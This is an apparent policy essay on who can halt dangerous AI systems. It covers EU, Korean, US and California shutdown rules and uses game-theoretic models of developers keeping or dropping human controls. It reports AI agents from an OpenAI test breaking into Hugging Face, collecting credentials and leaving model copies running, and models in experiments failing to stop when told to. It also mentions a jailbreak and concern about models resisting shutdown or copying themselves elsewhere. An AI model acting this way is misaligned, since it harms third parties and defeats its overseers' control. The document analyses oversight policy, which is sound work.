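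A pause is much easier when few people depend on the system. In July OpenAI said it had earlier given a small number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. They saw unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's usual tests had missed. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. OpenAI credits this to its decision to limit and monitor the model's use from the start.

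### Comparing the stops

Perez asks four questions about a stop: what people can halt, who may halt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The answers differ from case to case.

Anthropic could cut off access but could not separate users by nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. OpenAI could end a single test but had no quick way to find everything else running the same model. Hugging Face could stop the agents only on its own systems, so they could still attack someone else.

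Legal authority mattered less in the Hugging Face case than one would expect from Perez's overall figures. Nobody disputed that OpenAI could halt its own test or that Hugging Face could expel an intruder. But OpenAI lacked a clear rule about which employees should stop a test and when. Authority was the main issue in Anthropic's case, because the government used a power designed for controlling exports to withdraw a product domestically.

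The evidence needed for a stop bore little relation to the harm a mistaken stop would do. The government acted on a demonstrated jailbreak, without publicly showing that anyone had suffered harm, which led to the withdrawal of a product that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's responders let an internal test run even though they had evidence that agents were already misbehaving and a needless halt would only have delayed the test. If stops had been based on the expected harm from error, stopping the test would have required less evidence than withdrawing the product.

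The facts needed to decide whether to stop a system were also disputed or scattered. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and no independent body existed to settle it before the order took effect. In July, the evidence that would have identified the attacker was divided between two companies. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, while OpenAI held the agents' messages and the credentials they had collected. Neither company recognised what it had until OpenAI made contact about the credentials. Until then, OpenAI, which had developed the agents, didn't know there was an attack to stop.

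## Who may order a stop, and what does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to have a stop button, controlled by the company that uses the system rather than by a public authority. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The provider, which puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

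### What the AI Act requires

The overseers must also be able to notice anomalies, understand the system's limits, and override or reverse its output. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one. A provider could arguably comply with a stop that takes 24 minutes even if the damage is done in 20. The agent that cuts the company's cloud bill probably wouldn't need a stop button, because the Act classifies systems by their use, and ordinary cost-cutting isn't on its high-risk list.

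Article 26(5) also requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. OpenAI's responders had no such rule when they let their test continue in June 2026.

A national authority that finds a high-risk system dangerous can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most. The company's own staff carry out the order, and officials cannot press the stop button required by Article 14 themselves. Product-safety law usually works this way, but it suits a faulty hiring program better than an agent that can cause harm within an afternoon.

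The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. Article 93(1)(c) allows it to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, Article 93(1)(c) concerns models on the market, so an order to withdraw a model from customers would not have affected the unreleased research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

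Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Many of the high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The delay also covers the deployer's duty to suspend a system, but not the Commission's power over general-purpose models.

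### Korea, Vietnam and the wider survey

South Korea and Vietnam let officials intervene more directly. Perez cites the "emergency shutdown" in Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of a central government agency can ask a company to halt its system to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. This condition is clear but narrow. It would cover a delivery robot heading for a crowd, but not the deletion of a company's backups or the theft of passwords.

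Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect in March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. The authorities can also demand that they suspend or withdraw it.

Few governments have gone this far. Perez found the seven binding stop requirements in a survey of forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and a different selection would give a different proportion. More usefully, he found that none of the forty fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. A rule about restarts would have been relevant when OpenAI resumed testing too early on 7 July 2026.

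### How US officials stop models without a stop law

No US federal law specifically makes anyone responsible for halting a dangerous AI system. State laws mostly require companies to report incidents, assess risks or disclose information. In Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, President Trump acknowledged the risks of frontier models and agents, but Perez notes that he expressly declined to authorise compulsory licences or pre-release approval. Under the order's firmest provision, the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution happens only after the break-in.

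Officials have stopped models even without a stop law. In June 2026, they used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. The government's leverage over OpenAI came from voluntary agreements that let it examine models early. Without a stop law, companies had no published test for when a stop is justified and no appeal procedure designed for stops.

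### California's first attempt

California's legislature tried to require a shutdown capability in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered large models, particularly those costing more than $100 million to train, according to Techstrong.ai's *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly lists the main duties. Developers would have needed a safety protocol and a means of shutdown before they began training. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess its risks, subject to outside audit, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them.

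The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping training and stopping every copy and modified version under the developer's control. This definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded. The limit was sensible because a developer can't recall published weights, but it meant that the most widely distributed models would have been the least affected.

The bill passed both houses despite fierce industry opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public" (TIME, *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*). He objected mainly that it targeted large models whether or not their use was risky (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*).

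A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that requires transparency instead of control. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but they don't have to show that they can shut anything down. The reporting threshold is also high, because an incident must involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Supporters of stricter rules want a lower threshold that would include break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face.

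### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, revived the shutdown requirement when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

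Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) describes a bill that would cover a system only if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Companies would report covered incidents within 15 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

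The revenue test could leave out some of the systems that matter most. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so it might fall outside the law in its first months unless the rules treat it and its predecessor as one system. A model that its developer gives away may never earn enough to qualify.

The fines would also hurt smaller companies much more than larger ones. An operator that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a $20 million daily fine would be ruinous. One that earns $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day and could afford to defy an order for a while if it ignored the damage to its reputation.

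The bill's 15-day reporting deadline is too slow for an emergency. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. If the 15 days had started then, its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last copy of the research model. Homeland Security could act sooner if it learned of the danger some other way. Otherwise, its power would mainly help prevent a second incident or end one that a company was allowing to continue.

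The Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that such an incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or prompting it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.) The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Exempting tests is reasonable, because researchers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. But the exemption should end when the behaviour leaves the test environment, and the quoted wording is unclear about whether it does.

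### Other bills in Congress

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government more power over what companies do internally. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). "Internal use" would cover a research model that only the developer's staff can run. The bill would also require independent audits and incident reports.

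The main dispute about the FRONTIER Act is how far it should limit state laws. The bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. Trahan has since published an outline of a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going beyond the federal standard.

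The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and others introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write standards for organisations that use AI agents, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to order a stop. According to Crowell & Moring, the standards would cover several layers of security, among other things. They could help the engineer in the cloud example more than a federal shutdown order would, because a cabinet secretary is unlikely to intervene over one company's backups.

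Two measures share the name AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one, and on 24 September the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House. ITPro treats them as separate bills, so their provisions may differ. Kean says he wants to keep humans in control of complex AI systems.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Regulators would need to test for this carefully, because models in experiments have failed to stop after misreading a message or doubting who sent it.

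None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

The bill's sponsors will have more influence in the new Congress. House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and Moran will co-chair a new group of members working on AI safety. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is 31 and 11 votes short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto if every member voted. A shutdown law therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

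### California's recommendations of November 2026

After the summer's incidents, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies and outside experts to study a compulsory kill switch, among other measures, and to report by 16 November. The order didn't require companies to install anything, as CBS News notes in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Newsom also used the order to tell officials to speed up two new laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other creating a state register of AI auditors.

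The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends requiring developers to prove that they can shut down their models and allowing the state to order a shutdown. Both ideas are familiar from the debate over SB 1047. Random Lengths News adds that the state, rather than the companies, would set basic safety standards and could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

The developer would be responsible first for containing a dangerous model, and the state could step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. If disabling one dangerous function was enough, for instance, they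 might have to leave the rest of the model available.

An order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, because the harm could occur before a hearing ended. The developer could challenge the order and ask for a temporary injunction, but some developers would still lose business to mistaken orders. Officials would have to lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. The California Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance. These rules address part of Perez's complaint about restarts, although the end of an imminent danger doesn't prove that anyone has corrected the fault.

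According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would have to do more than promise that they can shut down a model. They would prepare plans with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would regularly test these containment plans and check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. According to the article, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

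The report would also shorten the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. For OpenAI, a 48-hour deadline starting on 20 July would have ended on 22 July, a week before the company found the last copy of the research model. An official could then at least have asked whether any copies were still running.

The recommendations aren't binding unless lawmakers adopt them. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). But legislators don't return to Sacramento until 7 December, which leaves them 16 days. California's constitution also makes most bills in a regular session wait 30 days for a first hearing unless three-quarters of the house waives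 the rule. Newsom had earlier raised the possibility of a special session, where the wait doesn't apply. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, told CalMatters that he would move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the proposal may survive even if legislators miss the December deadline.

### Who could order what

| Power | Who would decide | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
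|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | European Commission | When necessary and appropriate, for a general-purpose model on the market | In force |
| Korean emergency shutdown | Head of a central government agency | Urgent harm to life or body | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | US Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Under revision |
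| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of loss of control, if the developer can't or won't act | Not yet law |

The American proposals overlap. If Congress passed both federal bills and California adopted its report, three authorities could order the same company to halt the same model on different evidence. One might lift its order while another kept its own in force. Congress or the courts would have to decide which order prevailed.

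### Could officials misuse the power?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*) that a government kill switch would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He worries most about information technology, where a shutdown can also restrict speech. A president who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election might call the model a national security threat.

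The Kill Switch Act offers limited protection against this. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two other officials, but the same president appoints all three. California's proposal is stronger because it would require compelling evidence, the least restrictive measure and a court's review. Even so, the threat of an order might lead a developer to change its product before a judge could review the case.

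The withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that refusing to create a shutdown power wouldn't remove the danger either. A statute with a clear test would give companies a standard to hold officials to. But it would protect them fully only if it also stopped the government from using export controls for the same purpose. Otherwise, an official could pick whichever power had fewer conditions.

### Would the switch attract attackers?

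A control that can shut down an important system is a valuable target for attackers. *Reason* describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which would have given the federal government emergency control over the internet. Its backers abandoned it partly over concerns about free speech and partly because central control might have created a single point of failure.

The current American proposals are less centralised. Officials would send an order and each company would carry it out with its own controls, so there would be no master switch in Washington for a hacker to attack. Someone could still forge an order, but companies can reduce that risk by checking orders through a separate channel, as they should with any stop command. Someone could also break into a company's shutdown system, but that risk exists already, because a developer needs shutdown controls for its own emergencies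 whether or not a law requires them.

Regulators could make attacks on shutdown systems more damaging by prescribing a single design. If every developer used the same shutdown software, one flaw could let an attacker switch off all of their models at once. Regulators could avoid this by specifying how fast and how reliably a model must stop, and leaving the method to the developer.

### What would happen to everyone who depends on the model?

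Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown would do the most damage if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that small companies are especially vulnerable because they often depend on a single frontier model and have little money for alternatives.

Guccione and Barlet recommend that companies list the models behind their most important work, arrange a fallback for each and avoid relying on one supplier. These precautions are worth taking anyway, since a technical failure or the developer's own decision can also make a model unavailable. But the companies least able to take them would have the most to do. A law could help these companies by requiring developers to warn customers in advance where the danger allows it, or to keep a safer model available, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Fable 5.

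The objection applies most strongly to a power that can only switch everything off, and less to an order to slow a model, block one function or cut off agents while ordinary users keep their access. Both the AI Kill Switch Act and California's report allow measures short of a full shutdown, though only California's, as reported, requires officials to prefer them.

### Would companies stop at the legal minimum?

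Thierer also expects a legal standard to produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the rule required when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to respond immediately to a cyber intrusion.

He is probably right about speed. Hugging Face's staff expelled the agents before anyone in government could have identified which company to send an order to. The claim about competition is less convincing. With no federal requirement in place, most respondents to the Kiteworks survey had no tested shutdown for their agents. A minimum standard would lead many companies to improve their shutdown procedures, even if it gave the best ones no reason to do so.

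Guccione argues that the law would replace vendors' assurances with controls that customers can verify. That depends on the tests, because a company could satisfy a duty to "maintain a technical capability" with a document describing a shutdown nobody has tried. California's independent tests are better, provided the testers really are independent. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them, CalMatters reports. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

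Testing a stop switch can't show that people will use it, and in many of the agent incidents that Perez studied, people could have stopped the agent but didn't. A duty to suspend a system on reasonable suspicion, like the one in Article 26(5), addresses those cases more directly than a duty to have a switch.

### How much evidence should an order require?

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The bills do name an official, but they are vaguer about the other two questions, and terms such as "imminent catastrophic risk" leave much to that official's judgement.

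One standard of evidence is unlikely to suit every order, because the chance of disaster that justifies an order depends on how much the order costs and how much damage it would prevent. Suppose a model may be about to cause $1 billion of damage, the threshold for a catastrophic loss under California law. A full shutdown would prevent the damage but cost the developer and its customers $50 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 5 per cent (50/1,000). A slowdown that costs $2 million and would prevent half the damage is worthwhile above 0.4 per cent (2/500).

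Few people would call a 5 per cent chance "compelling evidence", so an official who applied California's phrase strictly would wait too long in this example, even leaving deaths aside. But officials who acted on every 5 per cent chance would be wrong 19 times out of 20, which is hard to defend in court and would soon discredit the power. The law could instead let officials impose a short slowdown on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for a full or lengthy shutdown. California's least-restrictive rule limits what officials may do once they have enough evidence, but it doesn't let them take a mild measure on weaker evidence.

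Clearer wording won't help if officials can't see what is happening inside the company. Perez proposes giving supervisory authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. He would also let authorities order a halt at the infrastructure level, for example by the company that runs the servers. That would matter if a developer refused to comply, or if nobody could identify the developer of agents that were still running.

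A server provider in another country could ignore a shutdown order. Thierer notes that "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems", and he fears that a shutdown law would put American developers at a disadvantage against competitors who don't have to follow it.

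## Why would every party have to keep these controls?

Thierer's point about foreign competitors can also support the opposite policy. If a shutdown law would burden American developers but not Chinese ones, one answer is to have no such law, and another is to persuade the Chinese developers to accept the same limits. The argument from competition is that human checks take time and money, so a party that drops them may gain an edge, and its rivals may then drop theirs to keep up.

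The other argument for reciprocity is that a system its owner can't stop may harm people who have perfect control of their own systems. This would hold even if nobody competed. For example, a better off switch for its own AI could not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents.

### What the controls cost

Suppose the cloud agent takes 1,000 actions on a job, one every five seconds, and finishes in about 83 minutes. If an engineer spends ten seconds approving each action, the job takes 250 minutes. A rival company whose agent never asks for approval could do three such jobs in that time, and customers who care mostly about speed would choose the rival.

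The company can narrow the gap by having her review only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up about eight in 1,000 actions, which would take her 80 seconds to review. But if each request waits 15 minutes for her attention, the eight requests add two hours. Software monitoring also uses more computing, roughly 20 per cent more in OpenAI's case.

Keeping a switch that nobody presses takes almost no money or effort, so a developer under pressure has little reason to remove it. The developer has much more reason to cut the approvals, monitoring and delays that allow people to decide when to use the switch. If it cut them, it would be in the same position as Wiener's factory owner.

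### A game with two developers

In a simple model, two rival developers each choose whether to keep or remove the controls that let people stop or redirect their AI systems. If both keep them, each gets 3 points. If only one removes them, it wins customers and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both remove them, neither wins customers from the other, and each gets 2 rather than 3 because each is exposed to accidents caused by the other's system.

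A developer that removes its controls is also exposed to its own system. Let c be the loss it should expect from this, meaning the chance that the system goes wrong and nobody can stop it, multiplied by what that would cost the developer. Its payoffs are then:

| | The other keeps controls | The other removes them |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps controls | 3 | 0 |
| It removes them | 4 − c | 2 − c |

Against a rival that keeps its controls, removing them pays if 4 − c is more than 3, so if c is below 1. Against a rival that has removed them, it pays if 2 − c is more than 0, so if c is below 2. That gives three cases:

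- If c is below 1, each developer gains by removing its controls whatever the other does. Both end up with 2 − c, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- If c is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by copying the other. They may both keep their controls and get 3, or both remove them and get less than 1.
- If c is above 2, each keeps its controls regardless.

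The value of c also determines what kind of agreement the developers need. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to keep the controls is worthless unless something punishes whoever breaks it. When c is between 1 and 2, neither developer wants to cheat a careful rival, so each mainly needs confidence that the other will keep the controls. When c is above 2, they need no agreement.

### How large is c?

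Much of the disagreement about reciprocity is about the value of c. Some people think that agents rarely go badly wrong and that withdrawing a key deals with most of those that do, so they should put c near zero and expect developers to drop expensive controls unless somebody prevents it. Others think that an uncontrollable system could destroy the company that built it, and perhaps much else, so they should put c far above 2 and expect any developer who agrees with them to keep its controls without a treaty. Great alarm about AI is therefore a weak reason to want reciprocity, unless other developers underestimate the danger.

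If one developer underestimates c, both can end up worse off. Suppose the true value of c is 1.5 for each developer, but one believes it is 0.5. That developer removes its controls whatever its rival does. The better-informed developer would have kept its controls if its rival had, but now it gets 0 for keeping them and 0.5 for removing them, so it removes them too. Each ends up with 0.5 instead of 3. If better evidence had convinced the first developer that c was 1.5, both could have kept their controls. Research on how often systems deviate, and how much damage follows, can therefore partly substitute for a treaty.

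Research won't be enough if most of the harm falls on other people, because c includes only the developer's own loss. A company worth $10 billion might spend $300 million a year on controls. Without them, it would have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. Removing the controls would leave it $200 million a year better off on average, while everyone else could expect to lose $900 million.

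Making developers pay for the damage they cause would raise c, but only up to the amount they and their insurers could pay. A developer also has no more reason to keep its controls when its rival's system becomes more dangerous. If accidents caused by a rival without controls took another 5 points from the developer, its payoff would fall from 0 to −5 if it kept its own controls, and from 2 − c to −3 − c if it removed them. Removing them would still be the better choice whenever c was below 2.

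### Playing more than once

Rivals who expect to meet again can sometimes cooperate despite the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that c is 0 and the two developers choose again every year. Each keeps its controls until the other removes them, and then removes its own for good. A developer that removes its controls first gets 4 points instead of 3 that year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year.

Whether cheating is worth it depends on how much the developer cares about later years. Its discount factor, δ, is the value today of a point it will receive next year. The losses in all later years are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + ..., or δ/(1 − δ). Cheating isn't worth it if this total is at least 1, so δ must be at least 1/2. If c is 0.5, the gain from cheating is smaller and the later losses are larger, so δ only needs to be at least 1/4.

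The discount factor, δ, depends on both the interest rate and the chance that competition will continue for another year. For a company that borrows at 5 per cent a year, the interest rate alone would give a δ of about 0.95, which would make restraint easy to sustain. But if a developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that one year without controls would give it a lead nobody could reverse, δ is at most 0.4 and it would do better to cheat. Slow detection of cheating also raises the δ needed to sustain restraint.

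### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

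A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. By cutting its safety by a tiny amount, a team raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The price is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the price:

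s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

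In the model, teams are less safe when they know each other's capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, again with µ = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race, but the model covers only openness about capabilities. It gives the teams no way to show each other that they are taking precautions, which reciprocal restraint would require.

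Every team in the model suffers fully from a disaster, whoever causes it, yet still takes risks. A fully hostile team considers defeat as bad as a disaster, so it thinks it has nothing to lose. A large c may therefore fail to restrain a government that considers a rival's victory intolerable. In the game above, such a government's payoff would be far below 0 if it kept its controls while its rival removed them.

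The percentages depend on invented values and on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line, precautions always slow a team down, and teams can't make agreements. If developers compete for years without anyone gaining a decisive lead, the repeated game is a better guide. Armstrong and colleagues draw fairly modest lessons from their model, suggesting building trust, sharing technology, merging teams, and favouring kinds of research in which skipping precautions gains little.

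### The security dilemma

States can end up in a race even when none of them is hostile. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic paper on international politics, Jervis (1978) explains how states that want only to be safe can still threaten one another. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, and there is no world government to reassure them. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade.

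AI creates a similar problem. A system that finds flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can repair them could also find flaws in a neighbour's. A government that removes human approvals so that its cyber-defences can react within seconds may look to other countries as if it is preparing a fast attack. Unlike most security measures, an off switch threatens nobody, so a state can keep one without alarming its rivals.

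Jervis compares the prisoner's dilemma with a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but any of them may leave because he doubts that the others will stay. The two developers are in this position when c is between 1 and 2.

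A developer should keep its controls if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2 − c, so it can tolerate more doubt when c is higher. The threshold is 20 per cent when c is 1.8 and 80 per cent when c is 1.2.

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could ignore small disturbances in Europe, while Austria had powerful neighbours and felt it had to respond early. In the game, a developer that keeps its controls while its rival removes them gets 0. If it had enough of a lead, or good enough defences, to get 0.6 instead, then with c at 1.2 it would need to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival would keep its controls. Measures that protect a careful party from a careless one can therefore make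 an agreement easier to reach.

Even a party that trusts its rival today has to consider who will be in charge later, because leaders can't bind their successors. Officials also sometimes fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. Building seemed safer, but he had left out the possibility that neither would build. An official who asks only whether to lead an AI race or lose it also leaves out the possibility that neither side races.

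### One careless developer out of five

The argument from shared harm can be made with simple arithmetic, without any assumptions about rivalry. Suppose five developers could each cause a disaster that would affect everyone. As illustrative figures, take the yearly chance to be 0.2 per cent for a developer with good controls and 2 per cent for one without.

If the developers' risks are independent, the chance of a year without a disaster is the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. With all five keeping their controls, that is 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.998, or about 0.990, which leaves a 1.0 per cent chance of disaster. The other totals follow in the same way:

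| Developers with controls | Chance of disaster in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Four | 2.8% | 25% |
| None | 9.6% | 64% |

A single developer without controls nearly triples the yearly risk. The other four can do little about this by being more careful, because even if they reduced their own risk to zero, that developer would still leave everyone with a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year.

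A developer that adopts controls when nobody else has them still reduces the total risk from 9.6 to 7.9 per cent. On these figures, its controls help almost as much as they would if everyone else had them too (1.7 percentage points compared with 1.8), although most of the danger remains.

The case for including everyone also depends on how well the controls work. If they only halved each developer's risk, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the total risk would be 4.9 per cent with everyone complying and 5.9 per cent with one exception, so one careless developer would matter much less. Nobody has measured how much a tested stop reduces the chance of a disaster, so the tenfold reduction in the example is a guess.

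The table also assumes that other developers don't react when one removes its controls. If the argument from competition is right, some will follow, and the total will rise from 2.8 per cent towards 9.6 per cent. The two arguments are much stronger together, because one exception then also does damage by leading others to abandon their controls.

"Every party" here means every party whose systems could do serious harm far beyond its own premises, not everyone who uses AI. If the cloud agent deletes its owner's backups, the harm falls on the company and its customers, and preventing it doesn't require a treaty. Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls for third parties to decide which frontier developers have to prove that their systems are safe, and to try to spare smaller ones. Open weights make it harder to determine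 which parties the argument covers, because anyone may have a copy of a capable model.

### Don't they all want control anyway?

One objection is that if c is large enough, each party will keep its controls out of self-interest, so reciprocity adds nothing. A developer can hardly profit from a system that ignores its instructions, and a general has no use for a weapon that picks its own targets. OpenAI's behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some support, because neither of its two training pauses depended on a rival doing the same.

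However, both pauses were short and came only after its agents had done something alarming. Self-interest didn't make its responders stop the test in June, and it doesn't seem to have led most respondents to the Kiteworks survey to prepare a tested shutdown for their agents. People often underestimate a danger that hasn't yet hurt them, so they act on too low a value of c.

The objection is strongest for controls that take little time or effort. Once a company understands the danger, it has good reason to keep an off switch, issue keys that expire and rehearse a shutdown, whatever its competitors do. The objection is much weaker for controls that cause long delays, such as waiting for human approval or testing for months before a release. A company gains more by skipping these, and much of the benefit of keeping them goes to other people, so this is where a developer most needs to know that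 its rivals are accepting the same delays.

### Can one party reassure the others by going first?

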